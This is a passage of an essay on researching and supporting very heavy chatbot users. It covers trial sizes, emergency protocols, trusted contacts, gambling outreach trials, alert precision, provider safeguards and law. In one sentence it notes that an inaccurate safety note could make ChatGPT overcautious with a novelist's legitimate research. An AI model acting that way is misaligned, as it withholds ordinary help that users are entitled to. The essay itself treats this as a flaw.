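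Detecting an effect of 0.10 among the heaviest 1% of users takes about 3,100 of them, or 1,130 with that adjustment. A trial that recruited users at random would need 310,000 people to include 3,100 such users, so researchers have to select heavy users from logs before they randomize. Showing that heavy users respond differently from others takes even more people. Even if half the sample were heavy users, detecting a difference of 0.10 between the effects in the two halves would take four times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.10 in the whole sample.

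A trial needs more participants when its encouragement is weak. If a prompt changes the behavior of only one person in four, its average effect is a quarter as large as if everyone responded, and the trial needs 16 times as many people. If one in ten responds, it needs 100 times as many.

Trials also need to be large to detect rare harms. If the share of users who have a serious crisis during the study rose from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 of the heaviest users in each group to detect the change. Only a large provider could recruit that many, and it would have to decide whether the trial was ethical.

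A very large study of all users can't replace a study of the heaviest users because, as OpenAI points out, effects in a small group may not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform. If the heaviest 1% became lonelier by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by only 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that rise would take about 1.25 million people, while 126 of the heaviest users would be enough to detect the effect among them.

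### Measuring benefits as well as harms

The OpenAI and MIT trial was designed to study negative outcomes. Two of its four questionnaires, on emotional dependence and problematic use, measure only how much of a problem someone has. After the first week, participants averaged 1.45 and 1.20 on these scales, where 1 is the lowest possible score, so their scores could worsen far more than they could improve. The trial also didn't measure whether people learned to budget, finished their work or solved a problem that worried them.

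The deactivation experiment found no significant difference in the hours people reported working, but those who gave up AI may have got less done in the same time. At Alibaba, agents who used the assistant identified customers' problems 28% faster and got slightly better ratings, but customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Measuring only speed would have exaggerated the benefit.

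The result can also depend on how long researchers wait before measuring an outcome. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood immediately after a conversation was about 3 points out of 100 better with warmer chatbots than with colder ones. This advantage shrank over the month, and at the end the researchers detected no effect on emotional or social health. Yet people with the warmer chatbots were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship in the future. Whether warmth looked beneficial or harmful would therefore have depended on whether the researchers measured only mood or only sadness at parting.

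The trial also compared topics. After a month, people who had talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics (by 0.09 standard deviations). This could mean that personal conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group was better off and the personal group about the same, which suggests the second explanation is more likely. But this comparison wasn't randomized, so a trial meant to distinguish the two explanations should randomly assign some people to have no conversations.

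Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so trials should also compare the shares of each group that got much better and much worse, using thresholds set in advance. If 10% of heavy users who kept their chatbot got much worse, compared with 4% of those who gave it up, that would matter even if the two groups had the same average. A large gain in what people managed to do would also matter, because they would lose it if they had to stop.

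## Whether and how to intervene

Anyone who studies the heaviest users will eventually read something alarming, such as a suicide plan that mentions pills and a date. That message justifies an urgent response to one person, such as a phone call the same night. Long hours alone, such as nine hours a day of coding, don't justify such a call. Whether to offer help to everyone who uses a chatbot heavily is a separate question, because most of them are in no danger. Restricting their use is more drastic and needs its own justification.

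### When someone may be in danger

Researchers need an emergency protocol before they collect any data, so that the decision about how to respond isn't left to whichever student opens the file. The protocol should specify what counts as an emergency, who decides, how quickly they must act and whom they call.

The right response depends heavily on when a message was written. Someone who donates a chat history in June may have written about suicide in January. A message that old may justify a careful check on the person, but not calling an ambulance. If a study collects conversations or daily questionnaires as people produce them, its staff must either check for danger every day, including weekends, or tell participants plainly that nobody reads their answers in real time. Otherwise, a participant who reports suicidal thoughts and gets no reply may conclude that somebody read the answer and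 didn't care.

In a sensible protocol, a clinician first phones the participant, asks directly about suicide and helps them reach local services. If nobody answers, the clinician tries a contact the participant has named. The team calls emergency services last, unless the danger is immediate, because a police visit can badly frighten someone. The team also needs local emergency numbers for every participant, since a researcher in Boston can't reach an ambulance in Lagos by dialing 911. The consent form should explain when the team will break confidentiality, including any legal duty to report child abuse.

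### Anonymity against rescue

The better the privacy methods described earlier hide users' identities, the harder it is to find and help someone in danger. If Anthropic Insights reports a cluster of conversations about suicide, the outside researchers who read the report have no way to reach the people in those conversations. Making it possible to reach them would require keeping a record that a hacker, a court or a careless employee could use to expose them.

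One option is to let users consent in advance to having someone notified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, which OpenAI aims to complete in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

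A research team could offer participants the same choice when they enroll. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), people in support groups for suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they would like to choose a contact while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and people who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up. Choosing a contact in advance therefore probably works best for people who already have someone to turn to.

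A study can also give a separate safety team the key that links codes to participants, while researchers see only coded records. If researchers find something alarming, they pass on the code, and the safety team looks up the person and decides what to do. This covers participants who named no contact, if they gave the study a way to reach them. But participants remain identifiable for as long as the study keeps the key, and handing over a case takes time.

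The third arrangement is to offer every participant the same list of services, and perhaps a chance to talk to a clinician, whatever their data contain. No one has to identify individual participants, and the offer reaches people whose distress never appeared in a chat. The weakness is that a person in danger has to act on the offer.

| Arrangement | Who can be reached | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
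| Advance agreement | People who signed up | Misses those unwilling to name anyone |
| Safety team with the key | Every participant with working contact details | A record that could expose people |
| General offer of help | Anyone who chooses to respond | Nobody checks on those who don't |

A general offer of help is probably enough for a study of usage statistics or old donated chats. A study that follows people in distress from day to day should also have a safety team with access to the key that identifies participants, and should delete the key when the follow-up ends. Software on the participant's own device could add some protection without identifying anyone, by checking for signs of danger and displaying a helpline number without alerting the researchers.

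### Arguments about offering help

A company that can see someone is in trouble and can easily do something about it seems to owe them an attempt, especially if its product made things worse. This reasoning also applies to a university team that has read the messages, even though it didn't build the chatbot. But the argument is weaker when the company or team knows little about the person's situation. A clinician who has read a clear statement of intent knows something important. A classifier's flag is closer to a guess, and a place in the top 1% by minutes is barely evidence of trouble.

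Adults are also entitled to spend their evenings as they like, which is a strong objection to compulsory limits but a weak one to offers that people can decline. The objection is also weaker when someone has tried and failed to cut down, because a limit they set themselves would help them do what they already want.

Intervening makes privacy harder to protect, because offering help to particular people requires singling them out and often requires a stranger to read what they wrote. If users learn that certain statements can prompt a phone call, some will stop making them, and the chatbot may have been the only place they ever did. Clear rules about what triggers human review would reduce this effect, though probably not remove it.

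An offer can also carry stigma. An email about "your problematic use" could be humiliating if a partner or manager saw it, and the label would usually be wrong. A message that gives the number of hours and asks how the person feels about them makes no diagnosis. People may mind such contact less than companies fear. Sweden's state-owned gambling company phones customers whose gambling looks risky. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the 197 customers who answered a survey about the call described it as a good experience. However, customers who resented the call may have ignored the survey.

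The strongest objection to restricting use is that some people would lose something they depend on. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of student users said an AI companion had kept them from attempting suicide. Nobody can verify such an answer, but a provider that cut these users off would take a serious risk. The same review warns that people who feel helped by a chatbot may put off seeking help from a person while their condition gets worse. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether the user could get other help, which a provider rarely knows.

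### A six-minute phone call

The best evidence on contacting heavy users comes from gambling. Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020), in *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, followed customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, for a year after a randomized trial. The researchers drew participants from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most money, about 10,000 people. They formed 1,003 sets of three, matched on sex, age and net losses, then randomly assigned one person in each set to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. Participants had lost an average of 88,197 kroner in 2016.

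A companion paper, *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020), describes the call. Company staff trained in motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing, told customers that the company was contacting those who had lost the most. They asked each customer to guess their result for the past year and gave the true figure to those who wanted it. They then helped anyone who wished to set a limit or take a break. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter covered the same topics.

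The trial measured expected loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the average share the game keeps. Someone who stakes 1,000 kroner on a game that pays back 90% has an expected loss of 100 kroner, even if they win. This measure removes luck from the results. Over 12 months, expected losses fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group with no contact.

Regression to the mean could explain the 7%, because the trial selected people who had just had an extreme year. The effect of the call itself is therefore closer to 23 percentage points than to 30.

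These percentages come from a per-protocol analysis, which counts only people who received what the trial assigned them. Staff completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 people in the phone group. The analysis kept a set of three only if the phone call took place and the letter arrived, which left 596 sets. As a result, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. Someone who never answers unknown numbers, perhaps because of debts, would drop out of the phone group, while a similar person could remain in the no-contact group.

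People assigned to a call also cut back more than those assigned to no contact when Jonsson and colleagues compared everyone as assigned, whether or not staff reached them, so selection can't account for the whole effect. If the people staff didn't reach cut back by 7%, like those with no contact, the fall across everyone assigned to a call would be about 22%. That figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to start phoning people, because the company can't make them answer.

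More than 93% of participants were still customers a year later, so the contact didn't drive many people away. But the data cover only Norsk Tipping, which had almost 80% of Norway's regulated market, and some people may have moved part of their gambling elsewhere.

*Reaching out to big losers* (Jonsson, Munck and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the phone and no-contact groups and found the strongest effect in the subgroup with the highest expected losses. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to help the most extreme users. But attitudes varied widely among big losers. By the end of the call, staff judged 58% of the heavy casino players ready to change, compared with 26% of the heavy lottery players. The heaviest chatbot users, who include programmers, novelists and people in crisis, probably differ even more.

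### Sweden and the Netherlands

Follow-up studies in two other countries had similar results, but neither randomized who got a call. In Sweden, Hakansson and colleagues compared 1,420 customers who completed a call with 1,504 who didn't answer after three attempts. In the next four weeks, 10% of those who completed a call set a new or lower limit on their gambling, compared with 5% of those who didn't answer. Temporary self-imposed blocks on gambling were also more common among those who completed a call (11% compared with 8%). Average expected losses fell by about 25% among those reached and 19% among the rest. The share who stopped gambling entirely was 18% among those reached and 15% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

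People who answer the phone may differ from people who don't. The study also excluded 241 customers who answered but refused to talk. Nobody in the comparison group had the chance to refuse, so similar customers remained in that group. The customers who talked were therefore probably more open to changing than the comparison group.

Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, studied 2,576 online gamblers whom the Dutch national lottery company had emailed or phoned after noticing signs of a problem. They matched 1,592 of them with similar customers who had not been contacted. Over the next 30 days, about 60% of those contacted reduced the amount they bet by more than their matches did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Phone calls were not statistically significantly more effective than emails. If that held for chatbots,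 it would matter a lot, since a company can email millions of people.

The Dutch result does not cover the very biggest spenders, because the company had contacted all of them and there was nobody to compare them with. Any chatbot company that introduces a safeguard for all its heaviest users on the same day will have the same problem.

A company that earns money from heavy use also has a conflict of interest when it tries to reduce that use. Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator*, note that customers may suspect that an operator's call about their gambling is meant to keep them playing. They also warn that gamblers may take their money to a competitor. A worried chatbot user can switch even more easily, and at no cost.

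### When lower use is the wrong goal

Lower losses are a reasonable goal for gamblers, but spending fewer hours with a chatbot can leave someone worse off. A phone call that persuades a programmer to give up a tool that was saving her three hours a day does harm. If a call persuades a lonely man to move his nightly conversations to another company's chatbot, the first company will record a success even though his habit hasn't changed.

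OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The same announcement treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful, but someone who uses it compulsively also returns every day.

A trial of outreach should measure whether people have regained control over their use, sleep better, see their friends and get their work done. It should also count use across all services. Outreach may have worked for someone who still spends four hours a day with a chatbot but no longer does so at 3 a.m. It may also have worked for someone who sees the figures on their own use and decides the time is well spent.

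### How many alerts are right

Before contacting people, a provider has to know how often its alerts are correct. That depends on three numbers: sensitivity (another name for recall), specificity (the share of unaffected people whom the system correctly leaves alone) and prevalence (the share of people who are affected at all). Precision, which medical researchers call positive predictive value, is

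(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be excellent for something as subtle as distress in a chat. The table shows its expected results for 100,000 people from the whole user population, where the problem affects 0.15%, and for 100,000 from a targeted group, where it affects 5%.

| | All users | Targeted group |
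|---|---|---|
| Affected | 150 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 135 | 4,500 |
| Missed | 15 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | 950 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 83% |

The 0.15% is OpenAI's weekly figure for suicidal planning or intent. At 1.2 billion weekly users, this imaginary detector would raise about 13.6 million alerts a week, 12 million of them false. Reviewing each alert for five minutes would take about 28,000 full-time staff. For even half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86%.

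Targeting raises the share of correct alerts, but it leaves out everyone outside the group, where most of the cases may be. The 83% figure holds only if the detector works as well on the targeted group as on other people. Heavy users give the detector more chances to flag them wrongly. If specificity among them fell to 95%, only 49% of alerts would be correct.

Human review can also increase the share of alerts that are correct. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true alerts from the whole population and rejected 95% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct. However, staff would read the private conversations of about 1,000 unaffected people in every 100,000, and would dismiss about 14 of the 135 true alerts.

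The acceptable number of false alerts depends on how the provider responds to an alert. Showing a helpline to seven people who don't need it for every one who does causes very little harm. Messaging seven people's mothers would be far worse, and sending the police to seven homes would be indefensible. A provider should therefore set a different threshold for each response instead of using one flag for all of them.

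### What providers do now

OpenAI has published the most about its safeguards, but nearly all of its evidence concerns what ChatGPT writes. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model's score on a test of how well it handles emotional reliance rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version to 0.976 for the October version. This large improvement in the chatbot's replies doesn't show that anyone became less dependent on it.

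OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. The company has since tried to detect danger that builds up across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%.

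The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. A mistaken note about a novelist's research could make ChatGPT overcautious in her later chats. The system covers suicide, self-harm and violence toward others, so it wouldn't detect someone who was slowly losing control of their use of ChatGPT but showed no sign of immediate danger.

Break reminders are aimed more directly at heavy use. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has displayed a message during long sessions asking whether this is a good time for a break, which users can dismiss by clicking "Keep chatting". OpenAI announced the feature without reporting results. Counting how many people dismiss the message would be a start, but a randomized comparison could show whether it changes when users go to bed.

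Crisis referrals are the most common response to suicidal messages, but Zuromski and colleagues found no public data on whether young people use them. In one interview study of adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, no one reported using a crisis line despite the chatbot's referrals, and some found the referrals distressing. The chatbot could instead connect the person directly to a human counselor. Nobody yet knows whether this leads to better outcomes, so Zuromski and colleagues propose testing it.

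A more basic problem with Trusted Contact is that people have to know about it. When NPR tested ChatGPT in September 2026, the app didn't mention the feature to a new user during sign-up, and in voice mode it at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, though some of the heaviest users in its own research talked to ChatGPT aloud.

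Limits on use are common, but most exist to control costs, and customers can pay to raise them. Character.AI went further in autumn 2025, restricting users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then ending such chats for them. A restriction like this protects people from one product, but researchers can't learn from it where those people went next. Limits that people set for themselves raise fewer objections, and the Norwegian and Swedish callers helped customers set them, among other things.

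### What the law requires

Swedish and Dutch law require gambling companies to look for signs of problem gambling and act on them. Laws on chatbots require less and focus on suicide and children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.

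Neither law requires a company to contact someone just because they use a chatbot heavily. How far the laws cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT depends on how courts interpret their definitions of a companion. In the EU, ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act means OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to users' mental well-being, but the company can largely choose which safeguards to use.

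From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The total will show how often chatbots display a phone number, but not whether anybody called it. Zuromski and colleagues say that regulation is moving faster than the evidence about what makes chatbots safe for young people. Requiring companies to measure what happens after a referral would provide some of the missing evidence.

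### What OpenAI did after its study

OpenAI's safety researchers took one practical idea from the study of heavy use that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025: nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. The idea made no progress for months. According to The New York Times, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

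OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe harm to some users. In September it announced plans to let people add trusted contacts (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025), and it launched the feature in May 2026. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. The MIT lab later found that a newer model handled simulated mental health crises much better, but still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

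The skeptics were right that the study couldn't show that heavy use caused harm. But how much evidence a safeguard needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. A reminder that people can dismiss in a second needs far less evidence than a limit on their use. OpenAI could also have resolved part of the dispute by giving the reminder to a random half of users in long sessions in April and comparing how the two groups were doing in June.

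### Experiments on users

A company that tests an intervention such as break reminders usually doesn't ask each user first, just as with tests of other new features. In the United States, federal rules on research with human subjects mostly bind institutions that receive federal money, so a company testing a change to its own product may need no outside approval. It would be odd to require more permission for testing break reminders than for releasing them to everybody untested.

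That argument covers low-risk tests that people would probably accept if asked. It doesn't cover giving some users a more affectionate chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it. That experiment should require specific consent from people who understand the risk. Even for a harmless test, a company can publish a notice that it runs such studies, let people opt out and tell participants afterward what it did. Linking the results to people's messages or health records should require separate permission.

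Hakansson and colleagues decided against a randomized trial partly because it would have withheld calls from some people with very risky gambling. They argued that asking for consent first would not solve this, since the request might itself prompt people to change. Jonsson and colleagues did run such a randomized trial in Norway, with approval from an ethics board in Stockholm.

The Norwegian choice seems easier to defend when nobody knows whether a call works and staff can't phone everyone. If a team can call 1,000 of 10,000 people this year, drawing lots is at least as fair as any other method, and the results could help the rest. A company that can reach everyone could randomize the order instead, so that half the users get the offer in March and half in June. Neither design is acceptable for people in immediate danger. All of them should get the best help available, and a trial should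 compare two ways of providing it.

People outside the company should review the plan, including a clinician and ideally a few people who have been heavy users. If a trial could do harm, an independent board should also monitor the results as they come in and be able to stop it. The stopping rules need to be set before the trial starts. If the board checks five times at equal intervals and stops whenever the difference in serious crises reaches the usual 5% significance level, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial in which the two versions are equally safe. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check lowers that overall chance to 5%.

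That stricter threshold also makes the board slower to detect real harm. For a trial of a new feature that people can easily do without, the board might reasonably accept more false alarms. It should also pause the trial to investigate any suicide or psychiatric emergency that the chatbot may have contributed to, regardless of the statistical results.

Researchers should register the trial's main outcomes before it begins and have a written right to publish the results, including bad ones. OpenAI published its unwelcome findings about heavy use but had made no public commitment about what it would do with them, which made it easier for the break reminder to stall. Before a trial, a company could promise, for example, to switch off a feature within 30 days if it raises by more than two percentage points the share of heavy users who report losing control. Participants in the group that did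 worse should be told directly and be the first to get whatever worked for the others.
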